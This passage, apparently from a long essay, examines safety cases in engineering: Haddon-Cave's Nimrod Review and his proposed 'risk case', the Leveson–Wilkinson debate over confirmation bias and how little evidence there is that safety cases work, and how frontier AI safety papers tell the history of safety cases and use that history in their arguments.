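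SKYbrary's *Nimrod Review* quotes Haddon-Cave as saying that he judged people by the standards reasonably expected of them at the time, given their rank and role. This seems fair for H73, because an assessor in 2004 did not need hindsight to see that fuel near a duct at 400 degrees was dangerous, or that an unclassified hazard needed classifying.

The coroner and Haddon-Cave reached different conclusions about where the fuel came from. The coroner also recommended grounding the fleet until certain repairs were complete, but Haddon-Cave thought this recommendation rested on a misunderstanding of "as low as reasonably practicable". He also rejected the coroner's remark that the ministry had a "cavalier approach to safety", and blamed its structure, culture and procedures rather than indifference.

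### What he thought was wrong with military safety cases

The Review also contains a list of twelve shortcomings in military safety cases generally. Most of them have a counterpart in the Nimrod case.

| Shortcoming | What happened with the Nimrod |
|---|---|
| Excessive length and detail | QinetiQ signed off reports that it had not read |
| Obscure language | BAE attached vague calls for further work to many hazards |
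| Major hazards lost among minor ones | H73 remained among the unresolved hazards at handover |
| Searches through old design papers | Staff did paperwork and missed design flaws up to 32 years old |
| Routine outsourcing | The project team hired BAE and did not check its work |
| Little input from operators and maintainers | Crews at RAF Kinloss, the fleet's base, took no part, and few knew the case existed |
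| Cost out of proportion to the benefit | The case cost over £400,000 and left the main fire danger in place |
| Neglect of ageing | Managers did not track fuel leaks |
| Compliance for its own sake | Staff treated the case as a box-ticking exercise |
| Audits of process, not substance | The project team did not properly appoint anyone to audit the case |
| Arguing for safety instead of looking for danger | Those involved assumed that the aircraft was safe anyway |
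| Documents that nobody uses or updates | The case still did not deal with the duct four months after the rupture on XV227 |

Haddon-Cave called the overall result "paper safety". He told the nuclear industry that military safety cases had become "positively dangerous", because people relaxed once they had a thick, glossy document stating that the equipment was safe. Some consultants called their own output "bumpf", and in some firms secretaries had prepared the cases. He also thought long documents served to justify invoices.

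The length of BAE's reports was probably a smaller problem than some of the others. The reports did show that hazards were open, so a careful reader could have found the problem. A two-page summary would have been harder to overlook, but BAE might have left the open hazards out of it, as it did at the handover meetings. The more basic fault was that neither the customer nor the adviser checked the work.

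Haddon-Cave pointed out that Cullen had heard similar complaints about railway safety cases at the Ladbroke Grove inquiry. An assistant chief inspector of railways testified that using outside consultants to write safety cases was "completely ineffective". A former inspector said that auditors tended to chase paper trails and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate. Cullen published the report containing this evidence in September 2001, five months after work on the Nimrod case began.

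Haddon-Cave was also suspicious of argument diagrams, and his complaint about consultants included their oversized charts in Goal Structuring Notation. In his 2017 speech he warned that the top box in such a chart normally contains the claim that the system is safe, which can tempt an engineer to reason backwards from the desired answer. He had seen charts several yards long and thought their complexity gave false comfort.

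### The risk case

Haddon-Cave recommended that the ministry keep the concept of safety cases but reform it. He proposed renaming them "risk cases", because their purpose was to manage risk, not to assume safety. Each type of aircraft or other equipment would have one concise risk case for its whole life, backed by a single register of risks. The regulator and the armed services would write the risk cases instead of contractors, with a major role for front-line operators and maintainers.

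He summed up his requirements for a risk case in the acronym SHAPED:

- succinct
- home-grown
- accessible
- proportionate
- easy to understand
- document-lite

The change of name partly reflected advice from John McDermid and Tim Kelly at the University of York. They pointed out that no system is absolutely safe, so a safety case should argue that the system's operators control the risks and show where they still need to act. For old equipment, they thought assessors should look for present hazards and decide which to fix first, rather than reconstruct the case that the designers should have written decades earlier, which they considered counterproductive.

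Haddon-Cave also wanted to replace the definition in Defence Standard 00-56 with "A Risk Case is reasonable confirmation that risks are managed to ALARP." This is shorter, but it doesn't explicitly require the argument and evidence that the old definition did. QinetiQ had confirmed the Nimrod case without reading the reports, and under the new definition much would depend on what counted as "reasonable" confirmation.

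Writing cases in-house has a weakness too. Haddon-Cave wanted the regulator to own the risk case, though a regulator cannot easily reject a case it owns. Independence was one of his four main principles, along with leadership, people and simplicity. The ministry's own staff had also misjudged H73, so in-house work would have needed better supervision and people who knew the aircraft. The most useful part of "home-grown" may have been the role it gave the crews and mechanics at Kinloss, whom nobody had consulted.

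Eight years later, at the nuclear industry conference in Birmingham, Haddon-Cave still defended safety cases as "invaluable" and "here to stay", but he repeated that they were open to abuse and could become a "comfort blanket". He also quoted the head of the defence nuclear regulator, who had told him that "safety is delivered by people, not paper".

### What the ministry adopted

Haddon-Cave's main institutional proposal was an independent authority for military airworthiness. On 17 December 2009 the defence secretary, Bob Ainsworth, told the Commons how the government was implementing the recommendations. His statement covered a new military aviation authority, changes to the management of airworthiness and the ministry's relationship with industry, according to UK Parliament's *Defence Secretary makes Nimrod review statement* (2009). In his 2013 speech Haddon-Cave said the government had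 accepted almost all of his 84 recommendations and praised the new authority's progress.

The risk case was an exception. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, it was meant to replace the safety case, but the ministry reviewed the idea and rejected it. An AI paper has since suggested using the two together. The ministry's purchasing guidance, *Safety Case and Safety Case Report*, still uses the old name.

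The new Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases (MASSC)* also keeps the old definition of a safety case, in almost the same words as Defence Standard 00-56. But the ministry adopted some of what Haddon-Cave wanted. The authority requires the people accountable for the risk to life from flying an aircraft to show how they manage that risk. It also distinguishes the full safety case from a clear, concise report that summarises it, and its manual includes a chapter on common mistakes that uses the Nimrod as an example.

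The manual also shows that the old problems outlasted the Review. The authority's audits found that people understood safety cases poorly, especially while buying new aircraft. Too often a safety case collected evidence without connecting it to the claim that the aircraft was safe. The authority commissioned a study, completed in October 2016, and accepted its recommendations that safety cases be based on arguments and kept up to date throughout an aircraft's life. The ministry therefore eventually responded to weak arguments by requiring clearer ones, whereas Haddon-Cave's definition had dropped the argument altogether.

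Consultants also remained involved. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* reports that a second Nimrod safety case cost more than £3 million in consultancy fees, several times the cost of the first. Outside defence, the Office for Nuclear Regulation added an appendix on the Review's list of shortcomings to its guide for inspectors.

### The Review as a source for history

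Writers also cite the Review for the early history of safety cases. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* cites it for the claim that Britain formally introduced safety cases for the nuclear industry in 1965. The Nuclear Installations Act of that year does not mention them. The Military Aviation Authority's manual, which lists the Review among its references, repeats the error in a stronger form, with a footnote stating that the Act introduced a licensing regime that required safety cases.

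The Review is a secondary source for an Act of Parliament, which anyone can check directly. It is a much better source for the history of military safety cases, including the September 2002 date of the regulations that required them. By then, offshore platform operators had worked under a safety case law for nine years.

Haddon-Cave acknowledged how much Cullen had influenced his thinking, and quoted Cullen's view that a safety case should be "an aid to thinking". He also told the offshore industry that Nimrods had circled over Piper Alpha on 6 July 1988 to help coordinate the rescue.

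### How far the lessons extend

Haddon-Cave concluded that a safety case prepared with proper skill and care would have prevented the crash. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* takes this as support for the view that safety cases are crucial if people use them effectively. Others, notably the American engineer Nancy Leveson, criticise the approach itself. Haddon-Cave's conclusion is plausible, since the danger was visible and BAE had given it a number. But a competent hazard analysis could have found the danger without a safety case, so the crash is stronger evidence about the quality of the work than about the merits of safety cases.

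The ministry also had no outside regulator. It owned and flew the aircraft, wrote the rules for the safety case and decided whether the result was good enough. An offshore operator whose case left 40% of its hazards open would have had to send it to HSE, which could have refused it. HSE might still have missed the problem, since its inspectors later found faulty refuges on platforms with accepted cases, but at least one reviewer would have had no stake in finishing the project. An AI company that writes a safety case for its own board is, in this respect, more like the ministry than an oil company. The present Military Aviation Authority is more independent than the old project team, but it takes its powers from a charter issued by the defence secretary.

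Military flying also differs from other industries. According to the Military Aviation Authority's manual, the manufacturer, the maintenance company and the airline in civil aviation each make their own safety argument, which works because airliners fly in stable, well-understood conditions. Armed forces use aircraft in more varied and dangerous ways. The Nimrod was an extreme example because the RAF kept an ageing aircraft in service during two wars. BAE also began analysing it more than thirty years after the designers made their first mistake.

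## The engineers' dispute over whether safety cases work, 2008–2021

Haddon-Cave blamed the failures of the Nimrod's safety case on the people who prepared it. Nancy Leveson, a professor of aeronautics and astronautics at MIT, thought the method itself encouraged such failures. She argued this in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), a working paper released during the American debate about offshore regulation after Deepwater Horizon.

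Leveson uses "safety case" only for an argument that a system is safe. In the email thread *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, she excluded the final report that a company writes to show it followed prescribed rules (Leveson, 2014). She said everyone writes such reports and they need no special name. Some documents that British industry calls safety cases are partly reports of that kind, so her criticism does not apply equally to all of them.

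### Leveson's argument

Leveson's August 2011 slides, *Cost-Effective Safety Certification of Software-Intensive Systems*, summarize the argument. Her premise is that someone can always argue that a system is safe, and find supporting evidence, whether or not it is. This would do little harm if reviewers could easily tell good arguments from bad ones, so her conclusion depends on what authors and reviewers do.

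She says that people who write safety cases suffer from confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports a conclusion and to interpret evidence in its favour. Engineers asked to prove that a system is safe will concentrate on whatever suggests that it is. The Nimrod team, who already assumed the aircraft was safe, fit this description well.

Reviewers then receive an argument that already points to one answer. In *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, a contributor to the same mailing list describes a reader who faces hundreds of pages and cannot follow half of the mathematics. Such a reader may believe the conclusion because honest people obviously worked hard on it. The contributor thinks this bias deserves its own name. The distinction is useful because a shorter document might help the reviewer but would not make the safety case's author look harder for dangers.

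Leveson proposes that engineers look for ways a system could cause harm, and that certification stop relying on arguments for the system's safety. Her technique for finding such hazards, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), begins with a model of how people and machines control one another. Analysts work out which limits each controller must enforce to prevent an accident, then search for situations in which it would fail to enforce them, including some where every component works as designed.

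She reports that an analysis found so many ways an American missile defence system could launch by accident that the government delayed deployment and testing for six months. In a joint study with the Japanese space agency, her group compared STPA with a fault tree for an unmanned cargo spacecraft. STPA found every type of cause that the fault tree did and several more, such as missing or delayed feedback. Like Kelly's favourable reports on GSN, these results come from the method's inventor. They are also evidence for a better way of finding hazards, which an engineer could use while writing a safety case, so they are not evidence against safety cases themselves.

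Leveson's last premise is that there is almost no evidence that safety cases are effective. She adds that most of the safety cases she has seen in the safety literature are incorrect. Her counterexample is SUBSAFE, the US Navy's submarine safety programme, which has one of the best safety records in any industry and does not use safety cases.

Her slides also state that the Nimrod investigation placed "primary responsibility" for the accident on the use of safety cases. The MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk Management in the Oil and Gas Industry* makes the milder claim that they were a major contributor. Haddon-Cave blamed the safety case only for missing the danger, which older design decisions had created.

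### Her history and her claim about accident rates

Peter Wilkinson, the offshore regulator whose 2002 paper defended safety cases, answered Leveson in December 2011 in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*. He was defending regimes he had helped build, having spent ten years in HSE's offshore division and then led the design of Australia's national offshore safety authority.

Wilkinson corrected some of Leveson's history. She had written that government oversight of safety in England began after the Flixborough explosion of 1974. He replied that he had worked for the Factory Inspectorate, which dates from 1833. She had also suggested that the term "safety case" came from Cullen's report on Piper Alpha. On the next page, she had described the Nuclear Installations Act 1965 as requiring operators to create and maintain a safety case, which is a common error about the Act. Wilkinson pointed out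 the tension between the two statements. In 2014 Leveson still believed that safety cases came into being only after Piper Alpha.

Supporters have also got dates wrong. Kelly (2011), in *Introduction to Safety Cases*, puts both Piper Alpha and the Clapham rail crash in the 1990s, though both happened in 1988. None of these mistakes affects the argument about bias.

Leveson wrote that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, had "experienced much higher accident rates". Wilkinson found no source for this in her paper and said the published North Sea data did not support it. The data he cited start in the late 1990s, several years after the safety case regime began, so they cannot show whether the regime improved or worsened safety.

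Even an accurate comparison between industries would prove little. Governments tend to require safety cases where the work is dangerous or a disaster has just happened, so those industries could have more accidents than others even if safety cases helped. In her 2014 emails, Leveson called it "dicey at best" to tie accident rates in different countries to their ways of regulating safety, a warning that applies to her own earlier sentence about offshore oil. She noted that Britain had a good record on workplace safety at least a century before it had safety cases.

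The comparison with SUBSAFE has the same problem. Wilkinson observed that one organisation runs the American nuclear submarines, which belong to only a few classes, while many companies operate offshore installations, which differ even when they look alike. He thought this uniformity made detailed rules possible for submarines.

The two also disagreed about motives. Leveson said her paper had prompted many calls from government employees, company lawyers and engineers. She concluded from these calls that some American companies promoting safety cases wanted to escape strict procedural standards and save money on hazard analysis. Wilkinson had objected to a similar suggestion in the paper, because the British requirements were expensive to meet and came from Cullen's inquiry. Both accounts may be true, since a safety case can add to a company's work when a strong regulator demands it, and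 reduce that work when it replaces detailed rules and nobody examines it closely.

### How an assessor decides

Even an unbiased assessor who reads every page of a safety case has to decide whether the argument is good enough, and four software engineers associated with McMaster University in Canada thought nobody had told assessors how. In *The Recent Trend to Assurance Cases*, Maibaum, Wassyng and colleagues (2010) contrasted safety cases with the Canadian standard for concrete structures, which requires, for example, that concrete in thin shells have a compressive strength of at least 20 megapascals after 28 days. An inspector can test this by crushing a sample, and two inspectors should agree on the result.

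They saw no comparable test for a safety case. Assessors may also meet different kinds of evidence and argument in every submission, so they have little chance to build expertise. They thought templates might help, but probably not enough. They predicted that regulators would be unable to cope with hundreds of unique safety cases and that their decisions would become unreliable. They liked safety cases as a way to organise an argument, but wanted standards that also prescribe the analysis and the properties a product must have.

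The usual objection to detailed rules is that they reflect the past. Bloomfield and Bishop argued that such rules can create unnecessary dangers in an innovative industry, or prevent a firm from adopting the best current practice. Maibaum and colleagues answered that engineers update their codes often, and found it strange that safety advocates cared so much about creativity. They saw some merit in another objection, that firms may leave safety to whoever writes the rules, but did not think this had been a real problem.

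The weak point in their proposal is that software engineers had little to put in a code. By their own account, software standards rested mostly on anecdotes and few measures of a program's quality were accepted, whereas the concrete standard works because it rests on tested theories of how concrete behaves. The Canadians partly blamed safety cases for this gap, since a developer who can write a new argument for each product has less reason to settle on standard designs.

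Defence Standard 00-56 contained a compromise, the McDermid Square, named after John McDermid of York. Under it, less familiar problems and solutions require more extensive argument and evidence, and more independent people to check them. On this view, a code is enough for an ordinary concrete roof, but an unusual control system needs a safety case. The assessor of the unusual system still faces the difficulty that the Canadians described.

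Kelly had raised a related worry in 2008 in "Are Safety Cases Working?", an article for the newsletter of the Safety-Critical Systems Club. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2021), in *Safety Cases: An Impending Crisis?*, cite the article on the lack of skills and training in the field, including an imbalance between the people who write safety cases and those who assess them. An assessor much less skilled than the author cannot challenge the case, while a much more skilled one may end up telling the author what to write, which leaves nobody independent to review the result.

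Six years later, in *Software Certification*, Kelly (2014) criticised people who trusted compliance with standards even though experts disagreed about which standards were right. He also criticised those who trusted the safety case they had built and ignored the experience that standards contain. He considered both positions extreme and thought it sensible to combine standards with safety cases.

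### Whether a prescribed process avoids the bias

In the 2014 email thread, Les Chambers, a safety engineer, argued that every regulatory system is open to confirmation bias, because a developer always chooses which facts to show the regulator. He had written the safety case for an environmental control system in an Asian underground railway. It set out what the team had planned to do, what it had done and the evidence for this, and a log recorded how the team had dealt with each hazard. The railway's standards prescribed both the engineering process and the safety case, so he did not see the two as alternatives.

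Leveson replied that people who must follow a specific process do not choose which information to provide and cannot leave out the negative evidence. This is a good answer when, for example, a rule lists 200 tests and requires the developer to report every result, which leaves little room for selection. It is a weaker answer for hazard analysis, where the analyst has to judge what could go wrong and can stop looking too soon. Chambers similarly argued that a perfect record that a review took place often does not show whether the review was any good.

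According to *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*, the committee that chooses a standard's process in effect builds a general safety case for a whole class of systems, but usually does not state or record the argument. Committee members can be biased too, and outsiders cannot examine unrecorded reasoning. But a committee that writes rules for all aircraft software has less at stake in any one product than the company that wants to sell it.

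### Doubts in the argument and reviewers outside it

Some defenders accept that the people who write safety cases are biased, and want the method to correct for it. A contributor to the mailing list thread *Measurement + Control* thinks that stating the reasons for believing a system safe helps to combat this bias under any kind of regulation. The same writer concedes that too many companies write the argument after finishing the work, and that "not proper use of safety cases" becomes a weaker excuse each time. Habli and colleagues reject the criticism that companies only ever write safety cases at the end, but they take the risk of confirmation bias seriously.

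Before Leveson's paper, Bloomfield and Bishop had recommended combining three approaches: compliance with accepted standards, an argument for specific safety goals, and an investigation of known vulnerabilities. The third comes closer to the search for danger that Leveson wanted. But it still requires the author to show that the vulnerabilities are not a problem, and it begins with those already known.

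Bloomfield later developed Assurance 2.0 with John Rushby, a computer scientist at SRI International in California. They describe it as a more rigorous and critical interpretation of the safety case. They want the support for the main claim to be "indefeasible", meaning roughly that no credible new information would overturn it. To achieve this, engineers write specific doubts into the argument and address them. In the case for Kelly's industrial press, one doubt might be that the fault tree leaves out a worker reaching around the guard. The engineer would have to show that this cannot happen, change the press, or admit that the doubt remains.

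The method makes it harder to ignore an objection that somebody has raised, but a complacent team could still fail to think of one, or could fill the diagram with easy doubts that it knows how to answer. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* accepts the substance of Leveson's criticism here, that a good safety case also requires engineers to understand why the system may be unsafe.

Independent review is a check on bias in the people who write a safety case. Bloomfield and Bishop say its purpose is to have more than one person or team see the evidence, because a single assessor may have conflicts of interest or blinkered views. Wilkinson says this is why the British and Australian offshore regimes put so much weight on rigorous challenge by the regulator, and he complains that Leveson's paper pays too little attention to that challenge. He thinks that, at least in the past, regulators in both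 countries had somewhat higher quality, status and pay than those in the United States.

Leveson, who was advising the United States, doubted that its government would find regulators able to evaluate any argument a company might submit, or pay for enough of them. She and Wilkinson disagree less on this point than the tone of the dispute suggests, because both think a safety case needs a capable regulator. Wilkinson was describing countries that he believed had one.

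A presenter of The Safety of Work, a podcast that discussed the paper by Habli and colleagues, draws a different conclusion from the same shortage. Because regulators have limited knowledge, resources and access, the presenter argues, governments shift the burden of proof to the company. The regulator then doesn't have to discover how a plant operates, but it still has to judge the company's argument, and a company will more easily convince a regulator that lacks the expertise to object. Independent review can also fail altogether, as QinetiQ's did for the Nimrod.

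### What kind of evidence exists

Habli, Alexander and Hawkins called the evidence for the value of safety cases poor and warned of a "crisis of legitimacy". Researchers had spent two decades on notations, software tools, formal logic and ways to calculate confidence, but had done very little to find out whether safety cases as a whole improve safety. All three work at the University of York, where Kelly developed GSN, so they had no obvious reason to belittle the field's achievements.

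Much of the evidence on whether safety cases work is opinion. In 2017 Rinehart, Knight and Rowanhill published a study for NASA of what it means for assurance cases to "work", based on a literature review and interviews with practitioners. Habli and colleagues say the reviewed literature contained very little systematic empirical work. Rinehart, Knight and Rowanhill extracted seven claims, including that assurance cases are more comprehensive than conventional methods alone and that they offer a more efficient route to certification. Habli and colleagues consider the claims valuable but too broad to test directly. *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) is also a study of perceptions.

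An August 2003 review by the consultancy Vectra belongs in the same category, since its title refers to the "perceived" benefits and disadvantages of the British regime. Wilkinson quotes it at length and regrets that Leveson did not. Vectra found good support for the view that the regulations improved the identification and control of hazards, and some organisations were examining their operations systematically for the first time. Views on safety culture were mixed but generally positive. Some companies questioned whether the benefits justified the cost.

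A second kind of evidence consists of accounts of how people use safety cases. Habli and colleagues mention reports of large projects that used them successfully, citing an article on the Channel Tunnel's safety authority, but call these reports little more than detailed anecdotes. In a 2016 study funded by the Health Foundation, a British charity, Sujan and colleagues reviewed practice across several industries to ask whether healthcare providers should adopt safety cases. They too noted the lack of empirical evaluation. Such a review can describe how other industries use safety cases, but a hospital would also need to know whether safety cases made those industries safer.

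The third kind would measure outcomes, such as accidents, dangerous failures or hazards found and removed, with and without a safety case. Habli and colleagues found almost nothing of this kind. They stress that nobody has measured the effect of most other safety activities either. Leveson's alternatives and the Canadians' codes would need the same kind of evidence. They think the useful question is whether a safety case regime is better than the alternatives, and where, when and how.

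### How a study could settle it

Major accidents are too rare for a practical experiment that randomly assigns sites to a safety case regime or to detailed rules and compares the number of disasters. In an invented example, one installation in 1,000 has a major accident each year under detailed rules, and safety cases halve that rate. With 300 installations split into two equal groups, there would be about one accident every four and a half years. An 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance would require about 70 accidents, which would take about 300 years.

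If researchers counted serious leaks, or other events 100 times as common as disasters, they could finish in about three years. They would then have to show that fewer of these events mean fewer disasters. Wilkinson notes that this link does not hold for the most plentiful data, which cover injuries that keep people off work.

Habli and colleagues sketch a more modest study of aircraft software. It would compare three ways of justifying that the software is safe:

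- a structured safety case in GSN
- a detailed log showing that every risk is low or tolerable
- the documents required by DO-178C, the aviation industry's software standard

Researchers would use surveys, interviews and observation to find out how well the engineers understood the ways software failures could contribute to hazards. They would then count the safety events the software caused over five years of operation.

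The paper proposes doing this for two systems and predicts different results. A clearer and more rigorous argument might make very little difference for the wheel brakes of a piloted airliner, but it might reduce the number of events for software that taxis an aircraft with no pilot. Such a difference would support the idea behind the McDermid Square, that unfamiliar systems need more argument. The paper adds that too much mathematical formality could backfire, because it makes communication harder and hides uncertainties that are difficult to formalise.

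Such a study would be expensive, and managers are unlikely to pay for two or three versions of the same safety work. The sites would also differ in ways other than their paperwork. Habli and colleagues therefore expect most progress from case studies in real companies, designed to compare rival theories of how a safety case affects what engineers do. They see no point in testing whether safety cases have any effect at all, because safety cases at least cost money that could have gone to other safety work.

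Leveson's central claim is easier to test, because confirmation bias should be detectable long before any accident. Researchers could take the design of a real system, plant a dozen known hazards in it and give it to many teams of engineers. One group of teams would write a case that the system is safe, a second would list the ways it could cause harm, and a third would write a safety case with explicit doubts. If the first group found clearly fewer of the planted hazards than the second, Leveson would be right that arguing for safety biases the engineers who do it. If the third group did as well as the second, Assurance 2.0 would be a good answer to her criticism.

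The teams in such an experiment would not face a regulator or lose a contract if they found a serious problem, so the result might not carry over to industry. Habli and colleagues suggest that field studies could fill that gap by showing, for example, that a particular benefit appears only when the people writing a safety case expect a regulator to review it rigorously.

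## How frontier AI writing tells this history, 2023–2026

AI researchers took up the safety case while engineers were still arguing about whether it worked. In 2023 several papers on AI governance called on developers to provide evidence that their systems were safe, but did not specify what evidence. A 2024 California bill similarly called for a "positive safety determination". Clymer, Gabrieli and two colleagues found these requirements nebulous and tried to fill in the details in *Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems* (2024).

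Their paper and the one by Buhl and colleagues became the usual references. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, by Shaun Feakins, Ibrahim Habli and Phillip Morgan, two major international reports on AI safety cite both papers to define safety cases. Many readers in AI policy who know the history of safety cases will therefore have learned it from these two papers.

### What the texts say about origins

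Clymer and colleagues introduce the safety case as "a method of presenting safety evidence used in six industries in the UK". They cite a 2016 review by Sujan and colleagues for the number of industries, but don't say when the method began or mention an accident that prompted it. Their description suits a document or a diagram better than a regime in which a regulator can reject the case.

In Buhl and colleagues' short account, companies in energy, petrochemicals and transport traditionally showed that they were safe by following specific design rules. After "accidents in the 1960s-80s", people questioned this approach because it did not encourage companies to assess their systems comprehensively, and safety cases emerged as an alternative. The paper cites Leveson, a leading critic of safety cases, for the first part of this account and Kelly, a leading supporter, for the second.

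The decades fit the offshore and chemical industries but not nuclear power, where licensing followed a fire in 1957. The explanation fits less well, because only one of the three main British accidents in the period, Piper Alpha, happened under a developed set of detailed safety rules. The sinking of the Sea Gem and the Flixborough explosion exposed a lack of rules.

AISI, the British government's AI institute, says even less about the past. Its 2024 post quotes the definition in Defence Standard 00-56 and gives no history. Its researchers returned to the subject in *Safety Cases: A scalable approach to Frontier AI safety* (Hilton, Buhl and colleagues, 2025). *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?* (Buhl, Hilton and colleagues), a summary for a wider audience, calls safety cases "a widely used technique" and cites four earlier works but names no accident. Saying little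 about the past is reasonable for a research agenda, which can be judged on its technical ideas.

The fullest history comes from safety engineers. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025), by seven researchers at the University of York, dates the first safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965 and calls them a response to the Windscale fire. Offshore oil and gas followed after the Piper Alpha disaster, the railways after the King's Cross escalator fire of 1987 and the Clapham crash of 1988, and, most recently, high-rise housing after the Grenfell Tower fire killed 72 people in 2017. The paper presents this history as part of a move from checking compliance to setting goals.

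Their account is right to start before Piper Alpha, but like *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, it repeats the common error of dating safety cases to 1965. The railway history leaves out the break-up of British Rail, the immediate setting for the 1994 regulations. It also covers the railways' adoption of safety cases without mentioning that Britain stopped requiring them for railways in 2006.

### How far they claim that safety cases worked

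None of these histories includes the last step of the standard account, that major accidents then fell, or the figure of a 90% fall in offshore deaths. Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases are effective, and that such evidence is hard to produce. They add two points about the reputation of safety cases, that practitioners mostly consider them effective and that they are a recognised best practice in Britain. The first comes from the NASA study by Rinehart, Knight and Rowanhill, which collected opinions.

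Habli and colleagues are more cautious still, writing that industries adopt safety cases because of their "face validity rather than conclusive evidence of their utility", meaning that the method looks sensible. They cite the same 2016 review that Clymer and colleagues cite for the six industries, but Clymer and colleagues leave out this caveat. Mark Sujan, the review's lead author, is also one of the seven York researchers, so Habli and colleagues' summary of it is presumably fair.

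*Establishing AI risk thresholds*, from the think tank Centre for Future Generations, comes closest to claiming that safety cases have worked. It examines the frameworks that "have made safety-critical technologies like nuclear energy and aviation so safe", but it covers risk management in general, and its four sectors are nuclear energy, food, pharmaceuticals and aviation. *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* draws four lessons from aviation and four from nuclear power. Neither text includes the offshore industry among its sectors, although that industry has the best-known safety case regime.

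Aviation is an awkward precedent for safety cases. Buhl and colleagues list it among the industries that use them, which is true of British military aircraft and some air traffic systems. But airliner software generally has to satisfy DO-178C, a standard that prescribes much of the development process, so commercial aviation's good safety record supports detailed standards at least as much as it supports safety cases. Bloomfield and Rushby also used aircraft flight control as an example when they addressed an AISI conference in November 2024, but they were describing safety engineering as a whole.

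### The texts compared

The table covers what each text says about the history and regulation of safety cases. For the AISI researchers' 2025 work, it uses their own summary.

| Text | Origin and date | Accident named | Claim that it worked | Failures admitted | Regulator's powers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clymer and colleagues (2024) | None; used in six British industries | Nimrod | None | Leveson's criticism; Nimrod | Recommends revoking certificates |
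| Buhl and colleagues (2024) | Reaction to accidents of the 1960s–80s | None | Practitioners approve; little evidence | False sense of assurance | Approval before a licence |
| AISI (2024) | None; defence definition | None | None | None from other industries | None |
| Buhl, Hilton and colleagues (2025) | None; "widely used" | None | None | None from other industries | None |
| Habli and colleagues (2025) | Nuclear industry, 1965 | Windscale, Piper Alpha, King's Cross, Clapham, Grenfell, Nimrod | Potential benefits; no robust evidence | Paper exercises; Nimrod | Sets goals |
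| *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) | Nuclear industry, 1965 | None | Decades of use | Paper safety | Mentions the 1992 offshore regulations |

Only Habli and colleagues name Piper Alpha, and only they cite Cullen's report on it. The full standard account therefore rarely appears in these papers. Their usual, simpler claim is that AI developers might use safety cases because other dangerous industries do.

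The Piper Alpha offshore disaster, which killed 167 people, may also be too small to compare with the risks that some AI researchers have in mind. Clymer and colleagues give "thousands of deaths" or billions of dollars in damage as examples of a catastrophe, and Buhl and colleagues use tens of thousands of deaths. Piper Alpha and every other British accident that shaped safety case law would fall short of both death tolls.

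The two papers also differ on how unlikely a catastrophe has to be. Clymer and colleagues suggest a limit of 0.1% over the time a system is in use. Buhl and colleagues sketch a limit of one in ten million, which is 10,000 times stricter for a system in use for one year. Both limits are only illustrations, but the gap between them shows how much a safety case leaves open until someone sets the standard it has to meet.

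#### Failures and enforcement

None of these histories mentions an accident under a safety case regime. The only failure any of them names is that of the Nimrod, a military aircraft whose owner had no outside regulator. Independent regulators can fail too, as HSE's inspectors did at Ladbroke Grove, but a reader of these histories could conclude that having one would solve the problem.

Buhl and colleagues deserve the most credit on enforcement. They write that in nuclear power, petrochemicals and rail, a regulator must approve a safety case before it grants a licence to build or operate. This is a fair summary for British nuclear power and nearly accurate offshore. It is less accurate for hazardous sites on land, where a safety report does not need the regulator's acceptance. It is out of date for the railways, because the paper cites British legislation from 2000 that the government replaced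 in 2006.

They also suggest a milder arrangement, in which developers would have to submit safety cases but the regulator could not penalise them or restrict deployment. A government could learn about the technology this way before deciding whether it needed stronger powers. It would not be a safety case regime in the offshore sense, because nobody could refuse a case.

These histories almost entirely leave out the safety reports required onshore since 1984. Buhl and colleagues mention onshore petrochemical sites among the current users of safety cases, but none of the histories explains that Cullen had an onshore model to work from. This omission makes the 1992 regime look more like a new invention prompted by a single disaster.

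#### Workers and upkeep

Workers are largely absent too, despite their place in Cullen's recommendations. Habli and colleagues come nearest to discussing them when they warn that people may not feel safe to disagree with an AI system's decision, but they mean staff who use AI, such as doctors. The closest equivalent to a platform's crew would be the engineers who train and test a model. They are well placed to notice that a safety case is wrong, and their employer could dismiss them for pointing it out.

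The AI papers do better on keeping a safety case up to date. Clymer and colleagues want auditors to monitor systems continuously and to revoke certificates when new evidence invalidates a safety case, for example when users find a new way around a model's safeguards. They also limit each case to a fixed "deployment window", after which the regulator would have to reassess it. Buhl and colleagues want developers to begin the case while designing a system, compare the case's predictions with what happens in use, and decide in advance which events require a revision.

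### The critique from York

Feakins, Habli and Morgan object more to the methods in these papers than to the history. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments* they argue that AI researchers have borrowed the name and diagrams of the safety case but left out much of the risk management that should support it. If the methods differ that much, they say, AI researchers lose their reason for citing the older industries.

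They say that both founding papers rely on safety cases having been used "successfully" elsewhere. This goes further than the passages they quote, neither of which contains the word. Clymer and colleagues claim only that industries use safety cases. Buhl and colleagues admit that the evidence is thin and argue mainly from the advantages they expect safety cases to have for AI. They think that regulators would struggle to write good rules for such a fast-changing technology, that developers know more about it than regulators do, and that a handful of rich companies can bear the cost.

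Buhl and colleagues also list disadvantages of safety cases. Outsiders can check compliance with a public rule more easily than a long technical argument, and a regulator that relies on developers for information may become too close to them. Two members of the Burgoyne committee gave a similar warning about North Sea oil in 1980. These arguments do not depend on how well safety cases worked offshore.

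#### Deployment and development

The critique's most important charge is that AI researchers have reduced the safety case to a decision about deployment. Feakins and colleagues contrast this with aircraft engines, which are safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout development. Tests before release are only one part of the safety argument for an engine. They complain that an AI safety case often amounts to a claim that the developer tested a finished model and found nothing wrong.

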